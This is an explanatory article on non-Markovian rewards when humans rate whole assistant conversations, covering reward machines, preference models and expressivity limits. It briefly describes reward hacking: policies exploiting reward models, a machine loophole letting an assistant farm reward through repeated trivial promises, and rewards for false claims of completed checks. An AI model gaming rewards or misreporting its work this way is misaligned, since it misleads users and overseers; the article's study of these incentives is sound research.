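# Non-Markovian reward when humans judge whole conversations

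## Conversations, ratings and the Markov assumption

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards for its actions. A reward is non-Markovian when it depends on earlier events that the system's description of the present moment leaves out. This matters for AI assistants because developers train them partly on human ratings, and a person who rates a whole conversation responds to what happened along the way as well as to the final reply.

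Suppose a user finishing a short document asks the assistant to check one figure in it, and the assistant promises to do so before they are done. They then discuss the summary, the order of the paragraphs and the title, until the user asks for the final text. In one version of the conversation, the assistant provides the text and reports that the figure agrees with its source, while in the other it provides only the text, without keeping its promise.

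If the user had instead never mentioned the figure, the text on its own would be a complete answer, and a remark about a check would be an extra that might be welcome or confusing. If the assistant had promised the check and already reported it halfway through, the text on its own would again be complete, and a second report would only repeat the first. The closing reply can be word for word the same after all three openings, but a fair verdict (the rater's score for one whole conversation, or choice between two) still differs.

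### States, actions and rewards

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. Gaon and Brafman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, define it by a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function Tr that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function R: S × A → ℝ that assigns a number to each state-action pair. In a conversation, an action is one reply by the assistant, and the transition covers the user's next message, which the assistant can influence but not fix. The state is the information that a policy or reward function may depend on at a given moment, and the policy is the rule by which the assistant chooses its next reply based on that state.

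Rewards add up over the conversation to the return:

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ is 1, every reward counts equally, and lower values give later rewards less weight. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return.

A Markov reward, as *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) draws the boundary, may depend on the state, on the state and the action, or on these together with the next state, but never on the history. The restriction makes the problem tractable. When transitions and rewards both obey it, the best expected return from a state s satisfies Bellman's equation:

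v\*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ Tr(s, a, s′) v\*(s′) ]

An algorithm can then work out the best action in s without any record of how the process arrived there.

Many rewards do not fit. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, give the example of an agent that earns a reward for delivering coffee, but only if someone requested coffee beforehand. They therefore let the reward depend on the whole sequence of states so far, and called the result a decision process with non-Markovian reward, or NMRDP; later authors write "non-Markovian reward decision process". Gaon and Brafman put actions into the history too, as do Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*:

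R: (S × A)\* → ℝ

The star stands for all finite sequences of state-action pairs, so the function takes the whole history and returns one number. Umili and colleagues distinguish this case from processes whose transitions depend on the history. Conversations often have both kinds of dependence, since a user's next message also depends on more than the last reply, but the focus here is the reward.

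Such a function can't be written as a table because there are infinitely many histories. Bacchus and colleagues specify it with logical formulas that refer only to the past, reasoning that rewards should depend on what has actually happened. Applied to the promised check, one of their patterns would give a reward when a report arrives, a request came earlier and no report has come in between, so the agent gets the reward once per request. A stricter variant sets a deadline of k steps. Finite automata can keep track of the same information, which is the idea behind reward machines.

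### Markov relative to which state?

Whether a reward is Markov depends on how the state is defined. Gaon and Brafman note that the coffee reward is non-Markovian "if the state only records current requests and deliveries". The same reward becomes Markov if the state also includes a variable for an order that is still open. They hold that the state can be extended in this way in all but pathological cases.

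*Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Maillard, Munos and Ryabko, 2013) defines the Markov property relative to a state representation, which is a function φ that maps each history to one of finitely many states. An environment is Markov *with* φ if the resulting states, actions and rewards form a Markov decision process. The same environment may be Markov with several different representations. Similarly, *RM-VLM* (2026) says that rewards that are non-Markovian over the environment's states S become Markovian over S × U, where U is the set of states of an automaton.

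If the state in the story of the check contains only the user's latest message, no function of state and action can reproduce the verdicts, because they differ between openings while the request for the final text and the reply stay the same. Adding a yes-or-no entry for "promised check still outstanding" makes the reward Markov with respect to this promise. The state could instead be the whole transcript, which is the full text of the conversation so far from both sides. The transcript contains every promise made in writing, though a rater may also respond to things outside it.

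An agent can behave badly when its state leaves out relevant history. Gaon and Brafman point out that an agent unaware of the missing history may learn always to make coffee or never to make it, depending on how often people ask and how much the coffee costs to make. Similarly, an assistant that saw only the latest message could report a check in every final reply, in none, or at random, but it could not make the report depend on whether it had promised a check earlier. This problem, in which two histories that call for different actions give the policy the same state, is called state aliasing.

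### From comparisons to a trained assistant

Nobody has a ready-made reward function for a good conversation, so developers estimate one from human judgements, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In an influential early version, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and said which they preferred. They could also call the two equally good, or decline to compare them, in which case the pair was left out of the data.

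To turn comparisons into scores, most of this work relies on a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For two trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ (a trajectory is the full run of states and actions), *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives it as:

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(τ₂) − R(τ₁)))

The left side is the probability that the rater prefers τ₁, which depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a one-point lead for τ₁ gives about 73 per cent, and a two-point lead gives about 88 per cent. Elo ratings in chess use the same principle.

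Developers then fit a reward model, which predicts human verdicts, by adjusting its scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Next, they train the assistant's policy to earn high scores from the reward model, usually with a penalty for straying too far from a reference policy. According to the survey, the reward model learns to account for comparisons but is then used to train an agent, and this mismatch may lead to suboptimal policies.

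The Bradley-Terry formula also assumes that a rater's preferences can be represented by giving each option a single score. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on RLHF, doubts this because people's preferences drift during and after labelling, shift with context and framing, and can be cyclic when the material is complex. No set of scores can represent a rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, avoid the single score with a method that works directly with the probability that a rater prefers one conversation to another.

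The formula doesn't require a Markov reward, since R(τ) could be any function of the whole trajectory. Developers introduce the Markov assumption when they take R(τ) to be a sum of independent rewards, one for each state-action pair. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) identifies this as the traditional assumption in reward modelling, and the 2017 experiments also summed a latent reward over each clip.

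The promised check shows what a sum rules out. Let o be everything before the last exchange and c the closing reply, and let the state be the latest message only. Any sum of per-turn rewards then has the form

R(o, c) = f(o) + g(c)

and the advantage of reporting the check over staying silent is g(report) − g(silence), the same number after every opening. But the rater prefers the report while the promise is open and has no reason to prefer it once the assistant has kept the promise. No choice of f and g gives both results, however many comparisons the developers collect. *Dueling RL* (2021) analyses the general case, in which people compare whole trajectories and the score need not split into steps. The best policy may then itself depend on the history.

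### Rating a reply and rating a conversation

With turn-level feedback, the rater compares single replies to the same conversation so far. With conversation-level feedback, the rater judges a finished conversation or chooses between two that started from the same prompt. Turn-level feedback suits the simplest form of training, known in reinforcement learning as a contextual bandit, in which each prompt and its reply make up a complete task with a horizon of one step. According to a statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), many RLHF methods make this simplification and treat prompts as independent of one another.

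The argument for rating whole conversations is that a reply's value can depend heavily on what follows it. Shani and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that lacks the information to answer well. Users usually want a direct answer, but asking the user a question might be better here, and a rater can hardly tell before seeing how the user responds and how the chatbot uses the response. Their other example is a seller whose high opening price looks like a mistake on its own but may turn out to be a sound part of a bargaining strategy.

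A turn-level reward can depend on the conversation's history. A rater who reads the full transcript and compares two closing replies will notice that one of them leaves out a check the assistant promised earlier. However, a turn-level rater cannot see what happens after the reply she is judging. When the assistant makes its promise, "I will check that" looks better than "I cannot check that", but she cannot know whether the promise was worth making until the conversation ends. Conversation-level feedback also takes into account the consequences of each reply.

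Training over many turns does not by itself supply them either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) repeats the common finding that policies trained on next-turn rewards favour the immediate turn at the expense of the conversation. In its own multi-turn runs, a reward model scores each reply given the conversation so far, and the reward for the whole conversation is the mean of these scores. The policy still exploited the reward model, partly through habits also seen in single-turn training, such as asking several questions in one reply. Averaging also means that a broken promise in the last reply lowers only one score among many, whereas a human rater may let it decide the verdict.

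However, collecting pairwise preferences over long conversations is often impractical, according to *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025). Lambert writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people usually give a preference only on the final prompt of a conversation. Sometimes they give one on every response, and the conversation then continues from the chosen answer. *MUSIC* (2025) describes the resulting datasets as critically limited, because pairs that differ mainly in the final turn teach a reward model little about how to judge a whole conversation.

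A single judgment of a long conversation also does not show which reply was responsible for it. Shani and colleagues address this by valuing each reply by the expected final preference if the assistant gives that reply and then follows its current policy. In the story, the value of the promise would depend on how often the assistant goes on to keep it.

### How history enters a verdict

The simplest way a rating can depend on earlier turns is through consistency. An assistant that recommends a supplier at the start and warns against it at the end, with no new information in between, loses credit even if either piece of advice would be acceptable on its own. A rating can also depend on earlier promises. If the assistant promised to check something, delivering the final text alone is a fault only if it hasn't yet done the check. Impressions also accumulate, so a needless apology that goes unnoticed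 the first time is irritating by the fifth.

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* models such impressions formally. It treats the human as someone who watches a trajectory in order and carries hidden information h, which accumulates and alters the rewards for later steps. To reconstruct the person's preferences, a developer has to estimate the reward function, the starting value of h and the rule by which h changes. In a conversation, h corresponds to the rater's trust, mood, memory and expectations, which shape the verdict but which the assistant does not observe. The rater's irritation at the five apologies, for example, does not appear in the transcript.

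The choice of rater also matters. Lambert relays a question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who labels the replies should be the same person who wrote the prompts. Separating the two roles might reduce sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to flatter users or agree with them rather than tell them the truth. But a third party who reads the transcript afterwards did not wait for the check or rely on it, and may form a different impression from the user who did. Experiments are needed to find out how raters weigh a conversation.

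The assistant chooses the replies, the reward model scores them in training, and the rater gives the verdicts that the reward model is trained to predict. Each works from its own state, and the three states may differ. The assistant may have the whole transcript while the reward model scores only the last exchange. Or the reward model may receive the whole transcript, while the rater has forgotten that someone promised, many messages earlier, to check a figure.

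## Reward machines and what they can remember

A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads events, stores what matters about them in its state, and outputs rewards. The idea goes back to 1996, when Bacchus and colleagues wrote history-dependent rewards as logical formulas. Standard planning methods rely on Bellman's equation, which does not hold for such rewards. Searching through all policies that map whole histories to actions would avoid the equation but require a great deal of computation. Bacchus and colleagues' algorithm instead labels each state with enough information about the past to determine later rewards.

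The algorithm finds these labels by working backwards from the reward. Suppose a reward arrives whenever Q holds now and P held two steps ago. One step before a possible reward, the agent must already know whether P held on the previous step, so the label must record this. If P and Q are the only facts, there are four plain states and 12 labelled ones. Bacchus and colleagues prove that the labelled process is an ordinary Markov decision process and that its best policy is also best for the original problem.

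The number of labels needed depends on what the reward depends on in the past. Tracking whether the assistant has ever apologised takes two labels. Tracking whether it apologised exactly n replies ago takes 2ⁿ, or 1,024 for ten replies, because each of the last n replies will matter at some point.

Researchers later translated such formulas into automata and rewarded the agent whenever the automaton reached an accepting state. Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, point out that such an automaton can only accept or reject a history, so complex rewards need several of them. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced reward machines, which output the rewards themselves. The same four researchers set out the theory at length in *Reward Machines* (2020; journal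 version 2022). They argue that a programmer usually writes the reward function, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent.

### How the machine works

A designer first chooses a set P of events that matter, such as "promise made" or "check reported". In its simple form, the machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩ with these parts:

- U is a finite set of states, and the machine starts in u₀.
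- F is a set of terminal states, which can be empty if the task never ends.
- δᵤ: U × 2ᴾ → U ∪ F gives the machine's next state.
- δᵣ: U × 2ᴾ → ℝ gives the reward.

Here 2ᴾ is the set of all subsets of P, used because one step can include several events or none. Toro Icarte and colleagues also define a general form in which each machine state has its own reward function over environment states and actions. The reward can then depend on details that no event captures, such as the exact length of a reply.

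A labelling function L: S × A × S → 2ᴾ connects the machine to the environment. When the agent takes action a in state s and the environment moves to s′, the function returns the set of events that occurred, σ = L(s, a, s′). If the machine is in state u, it then outputs the reward δᵣ(u, σ) and moves to state δᵤ(u, σ).

The running example in *Reward Machines* is a small office grid where an agent should bring coffee to a desk without stepping on any decorations. The reward machine stays in state u₀ until the agent picks up coffee, then moves to u₁. Reaching the desk gives no reward in u₀, but in u₁ it gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. Stepping on a decoration ends the task without reward in either state. The same move onto the desk can therefore earn 0 or 1, depending on whether the agent has already picked up coffee.

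### Why the reward becomes Markov again

The reward in the office is non-Markovian over the grid positions, but it is Markovian over pairs (s, u) of an environment state and a machine state. The next pair has the probability

Pr(s′, u′ | s, u, a) = Tr(s, a, s′) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

and the reward for the step is

r = δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)).

Both right-hand sides refer only to the current pair, the action and what follows it. The machine updates u at every step from its previous value and the latest events, so earlier events can affect the reward only through u. Two histories that end in the same pair lead to the same future rewards with the same probabilities, so the agent gains nothing by telling them apart. This is called the product construction because the new state space is the product S × U. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that every policy earns the same expected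 return in the product as in the original problem with its machine, so Bellman's equation and the methods that depend on it apply again.

The construction makes the reward Markovian but does not change the transitions. Bacchus and colleagues state the same limit for their labels and assume that the environment is already Markovian. The environment state must therefore contain enough information to predict the user's next message, even when the reward machine tracks the history that the verdict depends on.

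Q-learning, a standard method that learns from experience, needs only a small change to run on the pair. It keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the return that follows if the agent takes action a in the pair (s, u) and acts as well as possible afterwards. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random. It then observes s′, obtains r and u′ from the machine, and corrects its estimate:

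q(s, u, a) ← q(s, u, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ q(s′, u′, a′) − q(s, u, a) ]

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the term with γ drops out when the episode ends. If the estimates fit in a table and the agent keeps trying every action in every pair, they converge to the true values.

An agent that has access to the machine can learn faster. After each step, it can work out which reward and next state would have followed from every other machine state, and update those estimates too. An agent that reaches the desk without coffee also learns how to get there once it has some. In 60 trials on four office tasks, this variant quickly learned to solve all four and clearly outperformed plain Q-learning on the pair, but it took about 32 seconds of computing time instead of three. This method is less safe with real users, because it assumes that the environment would have responded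 in the same way whatever the machine state. A user who is waiting for a promised check may write a different next message from one who is not.

### The promised check as a machine

The promised-check example needs three events: the assistant makes a *promise*, it *reports* a check, or the conversation *ends* with its closing reply. The machine has two ordinary states, u₀ when no promise is open and u₁ when one is. In this illustration, a promise gives a reward of +0.2 because it pleases the user, and reporting a check gives −0.1 because it adds length and effort. The end gives +0.5 if no promise is open and −0.1 if one is.

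| Machine state | Events | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no promise open) | none | 0 | u₀ |
| u₀ | promise | +0.2 | u₁ |
| u₀ | report | −0.1 | u₀ |
| u₀ | end | +0.5 | terminal |
| u₀ | report and end | +0.4 | terminal |
| u₁ (promise open) | none, or another promise | 0 | u₁ |
| u₁ | report | −0.1 | u₀ |
| u₁ | end | −0.1 | terminal |
| u₁ | report and end | +0.4 | terminal |

With γ = 1, the totals for four kinds of conversation follow by addition:

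| Conversation | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No promise and no check | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Promise kept | 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Promise dropped | 0.2 − 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Unrequested check | −0.1 + 0.5 | 0.4 |

The machine reproduces the pattern that no sum of separate reply scores could. When the user asks for the final text and a promise is open, a closing reply earns 0.4 with a report and −0.1 without one. If no promise is open, the same two replies earn 0.4 and 0.5, so the report is the worse choice. An assistant that makes a promise and keeps it earns 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, compared with 0.5 if it makes none. Q-learning on the pair therefore learns to promise the check and report it, provided the assistant can see the machine's state.

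Discounting can reverse the order of the two worse options, making a dropped promise worth more than saying nothing. With γ = 0.9, which Toro Icarte and colleagues used in their gridworlds, a reward eleven turns away is multiplied by 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.314. If the conversation ends eleven turns after the promise, a dropped promise is worth 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.314 = 0.169 when the assistant makes it, while saying nothing is worth 0.5 × 0.314 = 0.157. Keeping the promise is still best, at 0.326.

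The table also has a loophole. After a report the machine returns to u₀, where a new promise earns another 0.2. Each round of promising and reporting adds 0.1, so the assistant could keep offering trivial checks for as long as the user stays. Adding a third state, u₂, removes this incentive. The machine moves to u₂ after a promised report. A new promise there earns nothing and leads back to u₁, and all other rewards are the same as in u₀. The four totals do not change, but a second kept promise now lowers the total from 0.6 to 0.5. Toro Icarte and colleagues warn that agents may find unintended ways to collect reward, and that reward machines in general do not solve this problem.

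A machine can also help assign credit to individual replies. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues that adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to every reward leaves the best policies unchanged for any function Φ. In the promise machine, suppose Φ is 0.5 in u₀, −0.1 in u₁ and 0 at the end, with γ = 1. A promise then yields 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, and reporting the promised check yields −0.1 + 0.5 + 0.1 = +0.5. Closing the conversation yields 0 from either state. Every conversation's total falls by 0.5, so their ranking is the same, but the reward for keeping a promise now arrives with the reply that keeps it. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' experiments, adding such terms helped Q-learning in the gridworlds but not in the environments with continuous states.

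A designer who has verdicts can fit the rewards to them instead of guessing. Toro Icarte and colleagues suggest, as future work, that a person could specify the machine's states and transitions while an algorithm learns the rewards. For the promised check, the unknown rewards are p for a promise, c for a report, and e₀ and e₁ for ending in u₀ and u₁. The four totals are then e₀, p + c + e₀, p + e₁ and c + e₀, and average scores for the four kinds of conversation would determine all four unknowns. Comparisons would give p = 0.2, c = −0.1 and e₀ − e₁ = 0.6, but not e₀ itself, because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero. Verdicts on whole conversations can thus yield rewards for single events, as long as the designer has chosen the right states.

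### A machine for consistency

To penalise contradictions, as when the assistant recommends a supplier and later warns against it, the machine must instead remember the assistant's current position. The relevant events are *recommend*, *warn* and *new information* about the supplier, and the machine needs three states: no position yet (v₀), in favour (v₁) and against (v₂). A first recommendation leads to v₁ and a first warning to v₂, both with reward 0. A warning in v₁ or a recommendation in v₂ gives a reward of −0.3, again an illustrative number, and moves the machine to the opposite position. New information returns it to v₀ from any state. If information and a warning arrive in the same step, the machine processes the information first.

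The sequence "recommend, warn" therefore scores −0.3, while "recommend, new information, warn" scores 0, even if the warning is worded identically. The design is crude in that any new information lets the assistant reverse its advice without penalty, whether the supplier has gone bankrupt or only changed its opening hours. A better machine would need separate events for information that supports a reversal and information that doesn't, and someone would have to decide how to classify each piece of information.

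The two machines can run side by side, with their rewards added together. The full state is then a triple of the environment state, the promise state and the position state, and the last two have 2 × 3 = 6 combinations. Gaon and Brafman extend the state in the same way when there are several non-Markovian rewards, with one automaton for each. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Tracking the assistant's position on ten suppliers takes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states.

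### Where finite memory runs out

According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, a reward machine can express a history-dependent reward if the reward depends only on which of a finite set of regular expressions the history matches. Regular expressions are patterns built from sequences, alternatives and repetition, and finite automata recognise exactly these patterns. Regular expressions cannot express counting without an upper limit.

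A reward machine with a fixed number of states can't track an unlimited number of open promises. Suppose the assistant can make any number of separate promises, and the final reward should be +0.5 only if it has kept them all. A machine with K ordinary states must use the same state for two different numbers of open promises, i < j, because there are K + 1 numbers from 0 to K. If the assistant then keeps i promises and ends the conversation, it has kept every promise in the first case but still has j − i open in the second. The machine goes through the same states in both cases from that point on, so it must give the same final reward, even though only the first conversation should get +0.5.

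Some rules avoid this difficulty. If a rater deducts a fixed amount for every broken promise, the machine can subtract that amount at each promise and add it back at each report. It then needs no count, as long as the assistant reports only what it has promised. Real conversations also end, so a designer could set a maximum number of promises. But if it matters *which* promises are open, as when a report on a figure does not settle a promise about a date, n promises require 2ⁿ states, and 20 require more than a million. Toro Icarte and colleagues leave external memory and richer grammars to future work.

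Impressions that come in degrees pose a different problem for the machine. Irritation at needless apologies might follow a rule such as "halve it each turn, and add 1 for every new apology". Under this rule, every pattern of apologies produces a different level, so an exact machine would need 2ⁿ states after n turns. An approximate machine can be much smaller. One that stores only the last five turns has 32 states, and on a scale from 0 to 2 its estimate is never off by more than 1/16. A finite machine can therefore approximate a gradual mood quite well if the designer knows the rule, but nobody knows the rule for real raters because it is part of their internal state.

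Two people may also score the same conversation differently. If the totals for the promised check were Bradley-Terry scores, raters would prefer a kept promise to a dropped one in about 62 per cent of comparisons, and a kept promise to no promise in only 52.5 per cent. Raters would need to make roughly 1,500 comparisons of that last pair for a 95 per cent margin of error to exclude an even split. An ordinary reward machine outputs one fixed number for each transition, so it cannot represent such disagreement.

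### Events in free text

In a gridworld, the labelling function is trivial, because the event "coffee" occurs when the agent stands on the coffee square. In a conversation, someone has to write a rule or train a classifier to recognise a promise. "I will check that" is one, but "I could look into that" might be an offer, and "that should be easy to verify" might be neither. Reports of completed checks are even harder to label. A labelling function that takes only the text as input can detect the assistant's claim that it has checked a figure, but not whether the check took place, so the machine would reward the claim even if it were false.

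Labelling errors persist because the machine carries them forward in its state. If the labelling function misses a promise, the machine stays in u₀. A kept promise then scores 0.4 instead of 0.6, as if nobody had asked for the check, and a dropped one scores 0.5 instead of 0.1. If the function misses a report, the machine treats a kept promise as broken and the total falls to 0.1. Suppose the function misses a share m of promises at random but makes no other errors. Keeping a promise is then worth 0.6 − 0.2m on average. Once m exceeds one half, this is less than the 0.5 earned by promising nothing, so the best plan is to make no promises, even though the users in the example like kept promises.

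Toro Icarte and colleagues assume perfect event detectors, an assumption they call unrealistic in many real-world problems. They write that even if a designer knows how often a detector fails, it is unclear what the machine's next state should be. One option would be to keep a probability for each machine state instead of a single state, but this would make the state space larger and continuous. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) addresses the problem.

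### Learning a machine from data

If nobody knows how raters use the history, a designer cannot draw the machine, and an algorithm has to infer it from recorded conversations and their rewards. Gaon and Brafman combine reinforcement learning with two older methods for learning automata. With the first, L\*, the agent tests whether a particular sequence of steps earns the reward by trying to act it out. The second, EDSM, starts from a tree of all recorded histories and merges branches that the evidence does not distinguish. With either method, the agent adds the automaton's state to its own, continues learning, and revises the automaton when new histories contradict it.

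They tested the methods on two small problems. In the first, the agent chose repeatedly among several levers, and one reward required pulling lever 1 four times and then lever 3. L\* did much better than EDSM here because the agent controls the whole sequence and can easily produce any history the algorithm needs to test. The second problem was a 5 × 5 grid with stains to clean and fruit to collect, where 40 per cent of moves did not go as intended. For a reward that required cleaning all the stains before picking fruit, L\* made little progress in 25 million steps, while EDSM, paired with a suitable learner, found a good policy after about 8 million. For a reward that required two moves to the right just before picking fruit, L\* succeeded and EDSM got stuck. When both rewards were available, every version that had to learn its automata settled on a suboptimal policy.

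A conversation is more like the grid than the levers, because the assistant can't control what the user writes. If an algorithm requires a rater's judgment of one exact sequence of messages, that sequence might take a very long time to occur.

Most methods for learning reward machines also assume a given list of events and a labelling function, but Hyde and Santos's method infers the events from the data. It looks for conflicts, in which the same state, action and next state earned different rewards on different occasions. It then searches for the smallest machine that explains all the conflicts, starting with two states and adding one whenever no machine of the current size works. The steps that move the machine from one state to another are the "hidden triggers" of the paper's title. On four office tasks, the agent learned to perform optimally every time. The total time spent finding the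 machines ranged from 0.1 seconds for delivering coffee to about 12,000 seconds for patrolling four rooms in order.

In another of their experiments, an agent in a small kitchen world cooks, eats and leaves. One version rewards the agent at each stage, and the other gives the sum of those rewards at the end, much like one verdict on a whole conversation. Finding the reward machine took 4.4 seconds on average with staged rewards and 1,103 seconds with the single sum. When the researchers added washing up to the task, the staged version took 154 seconds, while the single-sum version had no stable solution after 100,000 seconds (more than 27 hours). The staged version is faster because rewards along the way help the algorithm tell histories apart.

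Both methods assume that the same history always earns the same reward. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) drop this assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, a longer version of a 2022 conference paper. They explain that if rewards are noisy, a standard learner either finds no consistent machine or builds an enormous one that fits the noise. In their stochastic reward machine, each transition outputs a probability distribution over rewards. They prove that two such machines lead to the same best policy whenever their average outputs agree, so the learner only has to get the averages right.

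The algorithm of Corazza and colleagues accepts an observed reward if it lies within a known margin of the machine's average. If a reward falls outside that margin, the algorithm first tries to adjust the averages, and looks for a new machine only if that fails. It also assumes that one reward distribution does not hide another. That assumption could fail if nearly all raters gave one type of conversation a low score but spread their scores for another type across the whole scale, because each low score could have come from either type. Corazza and colleagues also cite a proposal by Velasquez and colleagues to use a machine with probabilistic transitions when the noise takes finitely many values.

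Corazza and colleagues ran their algorithm ten times each in a simulated mining world and a simulated farming world. It learned the best policy in both, while a standard learner timed out because it kept trying to fit the noise in the rewards. They also tried repeating each surprising history several times and averaging the rewards. Averaging was slower in the mining world and got stuck in the farming world, where the agent couldn't reproduce the same history even five times. It would be harder still with users, who rarely have the same conversation twice, although several raters could score the same transcript.

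None of these experiments involved dialogue. The test environments were grids, levers and a simple farming cycle, apart from a simulated running robot and a box of moving coloured balls in *Reward Machines*. Most had few enough states to list. Hyde and Santos's method depends on having few states, because it finds a conflict only when exactly the same step recurs with a different reward. If the state were the raw text of a conversation, almost no step would recur, so the algorithm would find no conflicts and a machine with one state and no memory would fit the data perfectly. To learn about promises, the algorithm would first need a description of the text in which different promises count as the same event.

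## Theory: whether a longer state removes the problem

The simplest remedy for a reward that depends on history is to include the whole history in the state. Most assistants already receive the full transcript as input, so a developer could define the state as the transcript so far and do without a reward machine. If the verdict depends only on the transcript, this definition makes the reward Markov.

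### The transcript as the state

Let xₜ be the user's message in turn t and aₜ the assistant's reply. *Iterative Policy Optimization* defines the state as

sₜ = (x₁, a₁, x₂, a₂, …, xₜ)

The reward can be zero on every turn except the last, where it equals the verdict. The last state and reply together make up the whole conversation, so this reward depends only on the current state and action. The three openings in the story of the promised check are now three different states.

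Shani and colleagues set up multi-turn preference learning in this way. Their model has a context c (the initial prompt), a set of states, a set of replies, a fixed number of turns H, and a transition function p(x′ | c, x, y) for moving from state x to x′ after reply y. In a dialogue, the state holds everything up to the current turn, and the next state is the same text with the reply and the user's next message appended. The feedback is a comparison of two final states, z and z′, that grew out of the same prompt:

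P(z ≻ z′ | c)

Because a final state contains the whole conversation, a preference between final states is a preference between conversations. A developer who wants scores can fit a Bradley-Terry reward to the comparisons and assign it at the final state.

The construction also works without scores. Shani and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that raters like at least as much as any other when they compare the two. Against a fixed opponent, each final state has a definite probability of winning, and this probability can serve as a Markov reward. In training, the opponent is the current policy, so the reward shifts as the policy improves. The opponent also starts from the initial prompt, not the current turn, so a reply has to lead to a conversation that beats others that differed from the first reply onward. Shani and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges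 to the equilibrium, but only for the tabular case, where the policy has a separate entry for every state, which here means every possible transcript.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, show how little the argument needs. Suppose that a person's preferences over histories satisfy the four classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Then there is a utility function u whose expected value reproduces the preferences, and the reward for a new step t after history h can be the change in utility:

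r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h·t is the history h with t added at the end. Over a conversation, these changes add up to the utility of the whole conversation minus that of the empty history. Bowling and colleagues regard this case as trivial, but they note that computing the reward generally requires complete memory of the history, which a bounded agent or observer may not have.

### What a short state cannot express

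Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom to get a reward that depends only on the most recent step. When the same step t is added before two possible continuations of a conversation, h₁ and h₂, the axiom requires the difference in their utilities to be multiplied by γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1. An early step can therefore weaken a later preference or leave it unchanged, but it cannot reverse it.

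The promised check violates this axiom. In the reward machine for that example, a report adds 0.5 to the total if there was a promise and subtracts 0.1 otherwise, so the factor γ(promise) would have to be −5.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* approaches the question from the designer's side, with a fixed environment and a fixed set of states. It considers three kinds of task:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** Every acceptable policy must have the highest expected return, and every other policy must have less.
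- **An ordering of policies.** The expected returns must rank the policies as the designer does, though the designer may leave some pairs unranked.
- **An ordering of trajectories.** The returns must rank runs of a given length as the designer does, again with gaps allowed.

For each kind, the paper proves that there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward works. One of its counterexamples uses the logic of "exactly one of two", which can be restated as a conversation. A user asks two legal questions in a fixed order, and the assistant can include a reminder to consult a lawyer in either answer. The designer wants exactly one reminder and does not mind which answer includes it. The state is the current question.

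Let r₁ be the extra reward for a reminder in the first answer and r₂ the extra reward for one in the second. Compared with giving no reminder, the four policies earn 0, r₁, r₂ and r₁ + r₂. Both acceptable policies must earn more than giving none, so r₁ and r₂ must be positive. But then two reminders earn more than one, so no choice of r₁ and r₂ can express the designer's task.

A Markov reward can also fail to express a requirement to be consistent. In the paper's grid world, no Markov reward over positions can single out the four policies that each always move in one direction. An assistant that may use either British or American spelling, as long as it keeps to one, presents a similar problem if its state is only the latest message. The researchers also drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all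 of these environments, a Markov reward could not express some of the sets. The share it could express fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study three classes of task that come up in practice.

In multi-objective tasks, the agent has several reward functions and the designer has a rule for trading them off. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the designer's ranking of policies only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of the expected returns. Except in degenerate cases, it can't reproduce the ranking given by rules such as "safety first, then helpfulness" or "maximise the worse of the two".

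Risk-sensitive tasks penalise uncertainty. A designer might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this preference by applying a concave function to the return, so that each additional unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate show that when the discount factor is at least 0.5, no other Markov reward can reproduce the transformed return on all trajectories. The only changes to the return that another Markov reward can reproduce are rescaling it and adding a constant.

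Modal tasks concern what could happen as well as what does happen. Skalse and Abate give the example of an instruction that an agent should always be *able* to return to its starting state, whether or not it ever goes back.

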